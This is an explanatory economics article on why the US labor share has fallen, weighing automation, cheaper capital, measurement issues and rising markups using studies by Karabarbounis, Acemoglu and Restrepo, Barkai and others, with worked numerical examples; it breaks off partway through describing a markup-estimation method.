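# Who Gains from AI Productivity: Firm Market Power, Displaced Wages and the Falling Labor Share

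## What is the labor share, and how far has it fallen?

The labor share is the part of an economy's or a firm's output that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Economists long treated it as close to a constant. John Maynard Keynes called its stability in Britain and the United States between the 1910s and the 1930s "a bit of a miracle", and in 1957 Nicholas Kaldor listed it among the basic facts of economic growth. A year later, Robert Solow suggested the constancy might be an optical illusion. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, reviews this history and finds that by 2022 the US share had dropped to its lowest level since the Great Depression. It has since fallen further, to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure in an official series that starts in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

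Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the decline more pressing because it can do paid work that earlier machines could not, and because a small number of companies supply the best systems. If workers' share keeps falling, the income they no longer receive could go to firms with the power to charge more than cost, or to the owners of machines and computing capacity that replace paid work under ordinary competition. Both outcomes can have the same effect on the labor share, but they leave a government with different options. Antitrust law can act on high prices but can do little about cheap machines.

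### Three kinds of income

Output divides into three parts. Labor gets wages and benefits. Capital gets its normal return, which is enough to cover wear and tear and match what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The rest is pure profit.

Suppose a firm produces $100 of output a day, of which $60 goes to workers, $30 is the normal return on its equipment and $10 is pure profit. A new program that costs almost nothing takes over a third of the work and saves the firm $20 in wages. There are four possible recipients of that $20.

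| Who gets the $20 | Workers | Capital owners | Pure profit | Price of the output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the program) | $60 | $30 | $10 | $100 | 60% |
| The remaining workers, through higher pay | $60 | $30 | $10 | $100 | 60% |
| Owners of equipment, as the going return on capital rises everywhere | $40 | $50 | $10 | $100 | 40% |
| The firm, because no rival undercuts it | $40 | $30 | $30 | $100 | 40% |
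| Buyers, through a lower price | $40 | $30 | $10 | $80 | 50% |

Scarcity and competition determine which of these cases occurs. If rivals can adopt the same program, they cut their prices and the buyers gain. If the firm's customers can't easily leave, it keeps the money. When the buyers gain, the labor share still falls by ten points, even though the firm's profit in dollars has not changed and the buyers, many of whom are workers elsewhere, are $20 better off. A lower labor share therefore doesn't prove that any firm has market power or that workers as a group can buy less.

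Labor's is the only one of the three parts that appears more or less directly in the national accounts. The accounts list corporate profits, interest, rental income and depreciation, but a dollar of profit may be a normal return or pure profit. Economists estimate the normal return by multiplying the value of the capital by an assumed rate of return that investors require. They call the remaining income pure profit or, more cautiously, "factorless income". *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, a survey by Grossman and Oberfield (2021), reports that Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman asked in 2019 whether this remainder was monopoly profit, income from uncounted capital, or the result of error in the assumed return. They found none of the three explanations fully satisfactory but thought error came closest.

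### Why pay can rise while the share falls

In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein gives a rule of thumb that the change in the labor share equals pay growth minus inflation minus growth in productivity (output per hour). The share can therefore fall even when pay rises faster than inflation, if productivity grows faster than inflation-adjusted pay.

This happened in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics release, hourly compensation rose 4.5%, or 1.0% after consumer price inflation, while productivity rose 2.1%. The prices of what businesses sell rose 4.1%. Bernstein's rule, with business prices as the measure of inflation, gives 4.5 − 4.1 − 2.1, or a fall in the labor share of about 1.7%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page of the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, shows a fall of 1.6% (about 0.9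 percentage points), and rounding accounts for the difference between the two estimates. Workers' real pay rose a little but their share fell, partly because the prices of what they make rose somewhat faster than the prices of what they buy.

Bernstein points out that the rule concerns average pay. A chief executive's salary counts as labor income just as a cashier's does, so the labor share can hold steady or rise while most workers fall behind.

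### The formula

Economists often analyze the labor share with one relation:

labor share = (elasticity of output with respect to labor) / markup

The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm adds 1% more labor and changes nothing else. The markup is the product's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit.

A small example shows why the labor share equals the elasticity of output with respect to labor divided by the markup. A firm employs 100 hours of labor at $30 an hour and makes 400 units. One more hour would yield 3 more units, so an extra unit costs the firm $10 in wages. That hour would increase labor by 1% and output by 0.75%, so the elasticity is 0.75. If the firm sells each unit for $12.50, its markup is 1.25. Its wage bill is $3,000 and its output is worth $5,000, so the labor share is 60%, which is 0.75 divided by 1.25. In general, a firm that minimizes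 its costs pays a wage equal to what an extra hour adds to output, valued at the cost of an extra unit. The elasticity is therefore labor's share of output valued at that cost, and dividing it by the markup, the ratio of price to cost, gives labor's share of output valued at the sale price.

If doubling all inputs doubles output, the elasticities of labor and capital add up to one. Capital's elasticity is then 0.25, so its share is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The remaining 20% is pure profit.

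Automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before, lowers the numerator, labor's elasticity. If the elasticity drops from 0.75 to 0.60 and the markup stays at 1.25, the labor share falls from 60% to 48%, the capital share rises to 32% and pure profit stays at 20%. Market power raises the denominator, the markup. If the markup climbs to about 1.56 and the elasticity stays at 0.75, the labor share also falls to 48%, but the capital share shrinks to 16% and pure profit rises to 36%. Because automation raises the share of income going to capital's normal return and market power lowers it, much of the research on the labor share becomes a dispute over how to measure capital and its cost.

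The relation assumes that the firm takes wages as given. If a firm can hold wages below what workers contribute, its labor share is lower still, and the formula needs an extra term for that gap. The relation also describes a single firm. For a whole economy, the elasticity and the markup are averages, which can change when sales shift between firms, even if no individual firm's values change.

"Output" here means value added, which is sales minus purchased materials and services. This choice affects how large a markup looks. A firm with sales of $110 and costs of $100, half of them materials, has a markup of 1.10 on sales. The same firm has value added of $60 and labor and capital costs of $50, so its markup on value added is 1.20.

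### The official series, and what it would take to explain it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics series covers the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP). It excludes government, nonprofit institutions, farms and households (including the rent that owner-occupiers notionally pay themselves). News coverage often misses that the series doesn't cover the whole economy. For example, *A new low for American workers*, in the newsletter Popular Information, calls the number a share of GDP.

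The labor share stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century, according to New York Fed economists in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). It fell in the 2000s, sharply around the financial crisis, steadied in the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic. The share normally rises in a recession and falls in the recovery, but after the recessions of 2001 and 2008 it fell further than usual and did not rise again later in the expansion. The economists think the post-pandemic path looks more like the cycles before 2001, and they see little evidence that it will differ from past episodes.

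A record low in a single quarter is weak evidence, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps revising its recent figures. For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first published a labor share of 52.9% in August, then revised it in September to 52.8%, at that time the lowest on record. In November it incorporated the annual update of the national accounts, which changed the data back to 2021. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) is now 94.4 for the second quarter and 93.7 for the third. With the third-quarter share at 53.0%, this implies a revised second-quarter share of about 53.4%. That upward revision of 0.6 percentage points is two-thirds as large as the fall over the past year, and the next revision is due on December 8, 2026. Revisions of this size do not, however, cast doubt on the long decline.

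The labor share fell 10.9 percentage points, from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 to 53.0%. The November update did not change the 2000 figure. The formula shows how much each possible cause would have had to change to explain this decline. Because it uses ratios, the calculation does not require the level of markups or of labor's elasticity in 2000.

- If automation did nothing and market power did everything, the markup on value added would have to rise by a factor of 63.9 / 53.0, or about 21%.
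- If markups never moved, labor's elasticity would have to fall to 53.0 / 63.9 of its old value, a drop of about 17%.
- A mixture works too. Markups up 10% and the elasticity down 9% would give almost exactly the observed fall.

The September figure of 52.8% gives the same answers after rounding. For the firm whose materials are half its costs, a 21% rise in the value-added markup, from 1.20 to about 1.45, is a rise of only about 11% in the markup on its sales, from 1.10 to 1.22. Anyone comparing the required rise with published markup estimates therefore has to check which kind of markup the estimates use.

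Measuring from early 2000 also exaggerates the fall, because the labor share was at a high point then. Scheid (2026), reporting for S&P Global, gives an average of 62.4% for the 1980s and 55.5% for the years since 2020. To produce that drop, markups would have to rise by about 12%, or labor's elasticity fall by 11%.

Karabarbounis found that declines within industries account for roughly all of the fall in the US labor share between 1987 and 2021. The share fell in 16 of 20 industries, by about 12 points in manufacturing and 14 in wholesale trade. Growth in industries that pay a small share of their income to labor, such as oil and utilities, therefore explains little of the decline. Liberty Street Economics reports that declines within industries also account for roughly all of the fall in the payroll share, which excludes benefits, around each of the last three recessions.

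### How much of the fall is a matter of measurement

*Self-employment.* Self-employed people's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on capital. In Karabarbounis's example, an Uber driver earns something for the hours at the wheel and something for the car, but the tax authorities see only the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Grossman and Oberfield report that Michael Elsby and colleagues, who tested several alternatives in 2013, traced about a third of the apparent US decline to this method combined with the falling share of hours worked by the self-employed. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that the self-employed divide their income between labor and capital as the rest of the economy does. On that assumption, the total-economy labor share has fallen by about 6.5 percentage points since 1946,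 compared with 9.3 points if he assumes equal hourly pay. The official series closely tracks his equal-pay version, so the decline it shows is near the upper end of the plausible range.

Part of each year's output, called depreciation, only replaces worn-out equipment. If output is 100, wages are 60 and depreciation is 10, labor's gross share is 60% and its net share, measured after subtracting depreciation, is two-thirds. If the economy then shifts toward computers and software, which lose their value quickly, depreciation might rise to 16 and wages fall to 56. Labor's gross share would fall by four percentage points, but its net share would still be two-thirds. Matthew Rognlie (2015) and Benjamin Bridgman (2018) made this argument with real data and concluded that the recent net share is within its historical range. They regard the net share as the better guide to workers' well-being, because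 output that replaces worn-out equipment can't be consumed.

Karabarbounis defends the gross share, arguing that replacing equipment uses up real resources, that statistical agencies estimate depreciation instead of observing it, and that owners' welfare depends on income over many years rather than one year's net figure. The gross share is also the right one for the formula, because the elasticity and the markup describe production. Grossman and Oberfield show that among nonfinancial corporations both the gross and the net share fell by 6 to 7 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2010s. The net share had risen between 1940 and 1980, so its fall returned it to an earlier level, while the gross share fell to its lowest on record. Rognlie and Bridgman therefore weaken the claim that today's share is unprecedented, but the labor share has still fallen over the past four decades.

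Since the Tax Reform Act of 1986, many American businesses have reorganized as "pass-through" firms, whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns instead of at the company level. An owner who works in such a firm, such as a dentist or a consultant, has reason to take income as profit instead of salary, which lowers the measured labor share. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) recalculates the corporate labor share as if businesses had the legal form they would have had before 1986. This removes one-third of the decline between 1978 and 2017. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the corporate labor share fell from 62.9% to 57.9%, and the correction removes 1.6 of those five points.

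Earlier work by Smith and colleagues showed that pass-through profits drop steeply when an owner retires or dies young, which suggests that most of the "profit" was pay for the owner's work. Anmol Bhandari and Ellen McGrattan object that it may instead be a return on "sweat equity", the client lists and reputation an owner has built up. The dispute affects the labor share because this income counts as wages under the first interpretation and as capital income under the second.

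The self-employment correction from Elsby and colleagues and the pass-through correction from Smith and colleagues each remove a third of the decline, but the two thirds cannot be added to show that most of the decline is an illusion. The self-employment correction applies to the official business series, and the corporate sector has no unincorporated self-employed to correct for. The pass-through correction applies to the corporate sector, over different years.

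The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (2026) points out that tariff revenue automatically increases the nonlabor part of output, even though it goes to the government and not to capital owners. After removing taxes and depreciation, it finds labor's share within historical levels. Tariffs do affect the latest figures, but they can't explain the longer decline. The data firm Haver Analytics excludes taxes on production and imports and still finds that labor's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. Haver adds that the further, AI-driven fall many people expect has not happened yet.

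The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026) stresses that companies reinvested most of the growth in their profits. Net dividends and interest grew 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while household and government income grew 72%. This objection is weaker because, as Karabarbounis pointed out in 2023, if a company earns $40 and reinvests $20, the reinvested money still belongs to its owners and brings them returns later. The figures do show that owners have so far taken much of their gain in the form of larger companies rather than cash.

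Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues noted that the national accounts miss part of what companies pay in shares and options, so they understate labor income in years when such pay is spreading. A larger argument concerns software and research, which the accounts now treat as investment.

### Other countries

If the labor share fell in many countries at once, a shared cause, such as cheaper computers, becomes more likely than one specific to American firms or law. Neiman repeated this argument in a 2026 newspaper article. He and Karabarbounis had found declines in Germany and Japan, where labor laws or unions were strong, and in China and India, where they were not. The declines were generally largest where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest.

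The international evidence for a falling labor share is weaker than the American evidence. In Karabarbounis's update, the share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies and rose in Britain, Brazil and Russia. Only 16 countries have data going back to 1970, and their median loss since then is 8.6 percentage points. In the 57 countries with data from 1995, the median loss is 2.5 points, and the share rose in at least a quarter of them. The median loss is smaller partly because the period is shorter and partly because the set of countries is wider. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) raised a more basic problem, which is that American statisticians keep housing out of the corporate sector while some other countries do not, so those countries count rents on homes as corporate capital income. Bridgman found that the net labor share had not fallen in some advanced economies.

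### What survives every measure

Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the U.S. labor share, "however measured," is well below its level of the 1970s and 1980s. Karabarbounis built six versions, which differ in whether they include housing and government, whether they cover only corporations, and how they treat the self-employed. All six fell between 1946 and 2022. The estimated declines in trend range from 4.5 percentage points when housing is excluded to 9.3 points when the self-employed are assumed to earn the same as employees, with a median of 6.9 across versions and methods. The declines are more similar after 1996, at 1.8 to 3.3 points per decade.

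At the median rate of 2.2 points per decade, the labor share fell by a little under 6 points between 1996 and 2022. For the share to drop from 63% to 57%, markups would have to rise by about 11% or labor's elasticity would have to fall by about 10%. The decline in the official series from its peak in 2000 to the third quarter of 2026 would require changes roughly twice as large.

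## How does automation lower the labor share?

In the formula for the labor share, market power changes the markup and automation changes labor's elasticity. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, explain the effect of automation with a model that divides production into tasks. In their example, making a shirt means designing it, spinning the fibers, weaving, dyeing, shipping and selling. For each task, a firm uses a worker or a machine, whichever costs less, and people do the tasks that no machine can. If markets are competitive, the labor share is the fraction of total cost that goes to the tasks people do.

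In this model, automation means that a machine can do a task only people could do before. The task moves to the machine, and workers lose the pay that went with it, which is called the displacement effect. Firms switch only when the machine is cheaper, so the product costs less to make, buyers have more to spend, and demand grows for the tasks people still do. This productivity effect can raise wages, but it does not replace the lost tasks. Only new tasks in which people outperform machines do that, as when computers created work for programmers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

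### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose producing an economy's output takes 100 tasks, and each accounts for 1% of total cost, however cheap it becomes. People do 65 of them, so the labor share is 65%. If machines take over 10 of those, the labor share falls to 55%.

The average wage is the labor share times output, divided by the number of workers. If employment stays fixed, output has to rise by a factor of 65/55, or about 18%, to keep wages where they were. If output rises by 20%, wages rise by only about 1.5%. The last column of the table adds reinstatement, in which five new tasks for people replace five that machines did, so labor ends up with 60 tasks.

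| Rise in output | Wages if labor loses 10 tasks | Wages if labor loses 10 and gains 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −15.4% | −7.7% |
| 10% | −6.9% | +1.5% |
| 18.2% | 0% | +9.1% |
| 20% | +1.5% | +10.8% |

Whether output rises by 18% depends mostly on how easily the economy can add capital. Suppose firms can get as much capital as they want at the going return, and the new machines cost exactly as much as the workers they replace. Wages then don't change. Total pay also stays the same but falls from 65% to 55% of output, so output must be 18% larger, and all of the increase pays for machines. The economy needs about 50% more capital. If the machines cost less than the workers, wages rise, and machines about 8% cheaper would produce the 20% rise in output. If capital is scarce, output rises by less and wages fall.

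*Automation* (Restrepo 2023), a review of the field, shows that automation raises the average wage when there is competition, constant returns to scale and a plentiful supply of capital. Automation can still lower the wages of particular groups if those workers can't easily move to other work and the machines save little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace "so-so" technologies.

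Other assumptions give a bleaker result. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which a growing supply of data makes machines steadily more productive. In this model, if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel exactly and wages stagnate. If tasks substitute easily, automation stops short of a limit and wages keep growing.

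How far the labor share eventually falls depends on reinstatement. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) splits past changes in US labor demand into these effects. It attributes the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In the simulations of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance automation. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the assumed number of new tasks, which nobody can yet forecast.

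### The rival account: capital got cheaper

Another explanation is that capital became cheaper, without any change in how tasks are divided between workers and machines. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) collected corporate labor shares for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. The global share fell by about 5 percentage points, while the price of investment goods, such as machinery and computers, fell by 25% relative to the price of consumption goods. Labor shares dropped most where that relative price fell most. From this pattern, they estimated that firms raise their ratio of capital to labor by about 1.25% when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, which is an elasticity of substitution of about 1.25.

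The account holds only if that number is above one. Suppose capital receives 35% of income and its cost falls by 25% relative to the price of output.

- At an elasticity of 1, firms use a third more capital for each unit of output. They pay 25% less for it, so capital's share stays at 35%.
- At 1.25, they use 43% more. Capital's share rises to 37.6%, and the labor share falls by 2.6 points, about half of the global decline.
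- At 0.8, they use only 26% more. Capital's share drops to 33%, and the labor share *rises* by 2 points.

Most studies find an elasticity below one, as Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge. They reply that earlier studies mostly followed a single country over time, while theirs compares long-run trends across many countries. They also report that allowing for changes in markups barely alters their estimate.

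It is doubtful that cheaper investment goods explain the decline in the labor share. Grossman and Oberfield point out that these goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, while the labor share held steady. Many countries import most of their equipment, so cheaper capital may coincide with other effects of opening to trade. Glover and Short (2019) estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor near or below one and concluded that growth in capital per worker cannot explain the global decline. According to Grossman and Oberfield, the link between investment prices and labor shares disappeared when Glover and Short changed which data they included, and also when they counted interest rates as part of the cost of capital.

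Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute only part of the fall in the labor share to cheaper capital. In a later summary, *Trends in Factor Shares* (2018), they note that the capital share rose less than it would have if substitution were the only cause, and they give markups an important role. They had also used their model to compare two causes of the same fall in the labor share, and found that cheaper capital brought large welfare gains while higher markups brought modest losses.

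Automation can lower the labor share even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is not above one. The elasticity describes how firms respond when prices change, whereas automation changes what machines can do at any price. Restrepo shows that when tasks are poor substitutes, the tasks that automation makes cheaper shrink as a share of cost. This offsets part of labor's loss, but never all of it, within the firms and industries that automate. Whether the labor share falls in the economy as a whole is harder to establish, because wages change and activity moves between firms.

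The elasticity of substitution is also central to how AI affects wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In its model, better AI raises wages unless it replaces labor far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates mostly describe older equipment, so they are a poor guide to systems that might do nearly all work.

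### What happened to labor shares

Restrepo's review collects estimates for several technologies and countries. The American studies of robots and machine tools rely on advances made abroad, mainly in Japan and Germany. This makes it less likely that an American industry's own troubles explain both its adoption of machines and its falling labor share.

| Technology and setting | Comparison | Change in labor share |
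|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, US industries, 1990s and 2000s | From none to 10 robots per thousand workers | −5 points |
| Computer-controlled machine tools, US manufacturing, 1960–2010 | 10-point rise in the imported share of machine tools | −1.6 points |
| Automation patents, industries in several countries | 1-point rise in automation's share of patents | −1.3 points |
| Robots, French manufacturing firms, 2011–2014 | Firms that adopted robots against others | −4.3 points |
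| Robots, Spanish manufacturing firms | Firms that adopted robots against others | −6.5 points |

The French firms that bought robots also increased their value added by 20% and their employment by 10%. A firm can therefore automate and hire while paying workers a smaller share of its income. Much of that growth was business taken from competitors, so it is weak evidence about total employment.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the use of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery in 49 industries spanning the private economy. These technologies account for 45% of the differences between industries in how much their labor shares changed from 1987 to 2016, which is not the same as 45% of the national decline.

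Adding up such estimates can imply a larger fall in the labor share than the one measured. Automation's share of patents rose by about 10 percentage points in most countries between 1980 and 2015. If each point lowers the labor share by 1.3 points, that implies a fall of 13 points, roughly twice the median decline that Karabarbounis found for the United States since 1946.

Grossman and Oberfield explain why a fall in one industry's labor share need not mean a fall in the national share. Comparisons between industries hold the national wage constant, because every industry hires in the same labor market. When one industry adopts a technique that only makes each worker more productive, it needs fewer hours and still pays the going wage, so its labor share falls if capital and labor are poor substitutes. If every industry adopts the technique, the national wage rises and the labor share returns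 to where it started.

Grossman and Oberfield apply this objection to a study by David Autor and Anna Salomons, who attributed a fall of about seven points in the labor share of 19 countries between 1970 and 2007 to automation. Autor and Salomons could not observe automation directly, so they used each industry's productivity growth across countries as a proxy. They estimated a coefficient of −0.58 for the effect of productivity growth on an industry's labor share. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that technical progress that only makes workers more productive would produce a coefficient of −0.54, even though such progress has no long-run effect on the national share. The estimate is therefore consistent with automation having a large effect on the national share or none. Studies that measure machines directly are less open to this objection, but they can also miss the national change in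 wages.

Some studies find no effect on the labor share even within firms. They followed companies that received tax breaks for investment in the United States, subsidies for equipment in Finland, or a better supply of imported automation machinery in France. In all three cases, employment grew and labor shares did not change. Restrepo answers that these firms mostly bought more or better machines for tasks that machines already did, or machines for new products, and so displaced no workers. This may well be right, but if economists decide which purchases count as automation by whether the labor share fell, no evidence could count against the theory. Restrepo himself calls for better direct measures, and says that existing work can't yet establish what share of tasks machines took over in the past ten years.

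### What happened to wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo found, in a study cited in Restrepo's review, that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages in an American local labor market by 0.8% relative to other areas between 1990 and 2007. German researchers found a loss of about two manufacturing jobs per robot but no fall in total local employment, because young workers found jobs in business services.

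To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. They calculated the share of tasks each group lost between 1980 and 2016 from its concentration in routine jobs in industries that automated. Losing 10% of a group's tasks was associated with a relative wage decline of about 15%. Task losses explain 50–70% of the changes in the wage structure, and the result holds after controlling for markups, concentration, Chinese imports and the decline of unions.

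This comparison can only show which groups lost relative to others, because any gain that all groups share cancels out. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the full task model to estimate wage levels. In the model, automation cut real wages by 8.8% for men who had not finished high school and by 2.3% for women who had not. It raised productivity by only 3.4% over 36 years, and Restrepo puts the rise in the average wage at about 6%. That rise follows from the model's assumptions about competition and capital, so the wage data do not independently confirm it.

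That model also assumes that workers earn no more than they could elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, drop this assumption. Some jobs pay a premium because of union contracts, licensing rules or employers who pay extra to motivate staff. The "rent" in the title is this premium, not pure profit. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the full wage, including the premium, so it first automates the jobs that pay a given kind of worker the most.

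If a job pays $27 an hour to someone who could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $24, the firm saves $3 an hour by switching and the worker loses $7. Buyers may get the $3, but the other $4 is a net loss, because the economy now spends $24 on a machine to free up labor worth $20.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displaced workers, like the one in this example, had been earning about 35% more than they could have earned elsewhere. Within each group, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect the premium jobs to be. Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, including 10 percentage points from lost premiums. The cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but waste like the $4 in the example offset 60–90% of that, leaving a gain of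 0.3–1.3%. Therefore, not all displaced wages become someone else's income.

The size of the waste depends on wage premiums staying fixed. If workers and firms bargained over jobs as well as pay, the worker in the example would accept $23 to keep the job, and the firm would not buy the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo recognize this exception.

### Can a falling labor share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation can raise the average wage while lowering the labor share, and that it has done so. The average hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour. If the share is close to zero, so is the wage, however rich the economy. If the share is 100%, workers receive everything, but capital contributes nothing and output per hour may be low. The wage can therefore peak at a labor share somewhere in between. Autor and Kausik prove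 that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share at which the wage peaks depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. When the labor share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage.

To find out which side of the peak real economies are on, they fitted a standard production function to US data for 1954–2019 and to pooled data for eleven other rich countries from 1995. They conclude that the labor share is above the peak in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share (such as from 60% to 59.4%) raises wages by 2.4%. The share fell by about 0.1% a year, which added roughly 0.24% a year to wages, or 15.7% of real wage growth by their calculation. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by 6.1%.

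The theorem holds, but the estimates depend on the unit Autor and Kausik use for capital. Their estimated US elasticity of substitution is 0.92, close enough to one that the simplest case is a good guide:

output per hour = A × k^(1 − labor share)

Here k is capital per hour of work and A is the general level of technology. When k equals 1, output is the same at every labor share, so the formula treats automated and labor-intensive methods as equally productive. Automated methods produce more when k is above 1 and less when it is below 1. The US estimate of 2.4 implies about $180 of capital per hour, so k is 180 if we measure capital in dollars and 0.18 if we measure it in thousands of dollars. The choice of units therefore changes which methods the formula treats as more productive.

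With a labor share of 62% and the same elasticity, Autor and Kausik's formula gives a wage gain of 2.4% for each 1% fall in the share if capital is measured in dollars, and a wage loss of about 2.0% if it is measured in thousands of dollars. A real effect cannot depend on the choice of unit. The data do not determine which unit is right, because Autor and Kausik fix this part of the equation in advance instead of estimating it.

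In the 100-task example with k at 180, moving ten tasks from people to machines would raise output by 68% without adding any machines. By contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American automation raised productivity by 3.4% in total over 36 years.

There is therefore little reason to rely on the 16% figure. The weaker claim, that automation can lower the labor share while raising the average wage, has better support in Restrepo's general result, which does not depend on units. But that claim concerns only the average wage. Autor and Kausik accept that inequality may rise, that wages may fall in some sectors, and that workers who own little capital miss most of the gain.

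Both arguments also assume competition. Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall, with nothing to offset the drop, if market power had caused the decline in the labor share. In the 100-task economy, if higher markups cut the labor share from 65% to 55% and left output unchanged, wages would fall by 15%.

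## Have markups and pure profits risen?

No statistical agency publishes markups or pure profits, so economists infer them. One method estimates the normal return on capital and counts any income left after labor and capital costs as pure profit. The other estimates each firm's markup from its accounts. Both methods suggest that market power in the United States has risen since the early 1980s, but the estimated size of the increase depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

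### Profit as what is left over

Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, applied the first method to American nonfinancial corporations from 1984 to 2014. To get capital costs, Barkai multiplies the value of each type of asset by its own required return. Leaving out an adjustment for taxes, that return is

required return = cost of finance − expected rise in the asset's price + depreciation rate

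The cost of finance is an average of what lenders and shareholders expect to earn. Lenders' rates are observable. For shareholders, Barkai takes the yield on ten-year government bonds and adds 5 percentage points for risk.

In his example, a firm owns offices worth $880,000, with a required return of 5%, and laptops worth $70,000, with a required return of 41% because laptops lose value quickly. Its capital costs are $44,000 plus $28,700, or $72,700. If its value added is $500,000 and it pays its workers $360,000, its pure profit is $67,300, about 13% of value added.

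Between 1984 and 2014 the cost of finance fell from 11.3% to 6.3%, along with government bond yields, and the average required return fell from 18.9% to 13.3%. Cheaper finance gives firms a reason to use more capital, but their capital grew only a little faster than their output. The capital share therefore fell from 32% of value added to 25%, a drop of 22%, which is twice the 11% drop in the labor share. Pure profit rose by 13.5 percentage points, from −5.6% of value added to 7.9%. Barkai puts the increase at $1.2 trillion in 2014, or $14,600 per employee.

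Barkai finds that firms' capital costs fell from 49 cents for every dollar of labor costs in 1984 to 42 cents in 2014, so labor's part of total costs rose from about 67% to 70%. If automation had caused the fall in the labor share, capital costs should have grown relative to labor costs.

A profit share converts directly into a markup if returns to scale are constant, meaning that one more unit costs as much to make as the average unit:

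profit share = 1 − 1/markup

Grossman and Oberfield report that Barkai's estimates imply a rise in the average markup from 2% to 19%. Those numbers fit an earlier draft, in which the profit share rose from 2.2% to 15.7%, according to ProMarket. The profit shares in the published version imply a ratio of price to cost of 0.95 in 1984 and 1.09 in 2014. The 1984 ratio means that the average corporation sold its output for 5% less than it cost, which no business sector can do for long, so the level of the estimate is unreliable. The proportional rise in the ratio is similar in both versions, at 16% in the draft and 15% in the published paper.

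Barkai's estimate of the increase in the profit share stays above 12 points when he halves or doubles the depreciation rates, and rises to 16.2 points when he values real estate at market prices. He also tested for intangible capital that the national accounts miss, which could explain part of the residual.

The result depends far more on the falling required return. If the return had stayed at 18.9%, firms' 2014 capital would have cost about 35.5% of value added instead of 25%, and the profit share would have been −2.6%. By this rough calculation, the lower return accounts for more than 10 points of the 13.5-point rise in the profit share. Barkai notes that studies assuming a constant return find no fall in the capital share.

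A constant return is an extreme assumption, since the interest rates companies pay fell by several percentage points. It is more plausible that shareholders now demand a larger risk premium than in 1984. If that premium had risen by 3 percentage points over the period, the profit share would still have risen by 10 percentage points. Most of the finance research Barkai reviews finds a steady or shrinking premium, which would leave his estimate unchanged or make it too low.

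### Profits were also high after the war

Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, extended the method back to 1946. The profit share fell from the 1940s to a low in the early 1980s, so a series that starts in 1984 starts near the bottom. The share then rose, but in 2015 it was still below its level in the decade after the Second World War.

The longer series weakens the link between profits and the labor share, because profits shrank for more than three decades while the labor share stayed roughly level. Grossman and Oberfield also cite Karabarbounis and Neiman's objection that real interest rates jumped at the end of the 1970s without a matching rise in the labor share. Barkai and Benzell's estimates of the capital and profit shares move in almost opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. An error in the assumed return would produce the same pattern, because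 it would shift income between capital and profit without changing labor's share. Rognlie thinks the sequence of falling and rising markups "does defy the structural explanations" that economists usually offer, such as concentration.

Barkai and Benzell checked for such an error by comparing their series with four others: two measures of accounting profit, profits calculated with a constant cost of capital, and profits implied by another economist's markup estimates. All four fall until the early 1980s and rise afterward, though by different amounts. Only their own series shows high profits in the late 1970s, and that result depends heavily on how one measures expected inflation. The rise since the 1980s is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

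### Markups from company accounts

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates markups in four steps, without first estimating the price of capital.

1. They collect the accounts of publicly traded American companies from 1955 to 2016. These companies employ about 29% of private-sector workers.
2. From each company's accounts they take sales and the "cost of goods sold", which covers materials, energy and the pay of workers directly involved in production.
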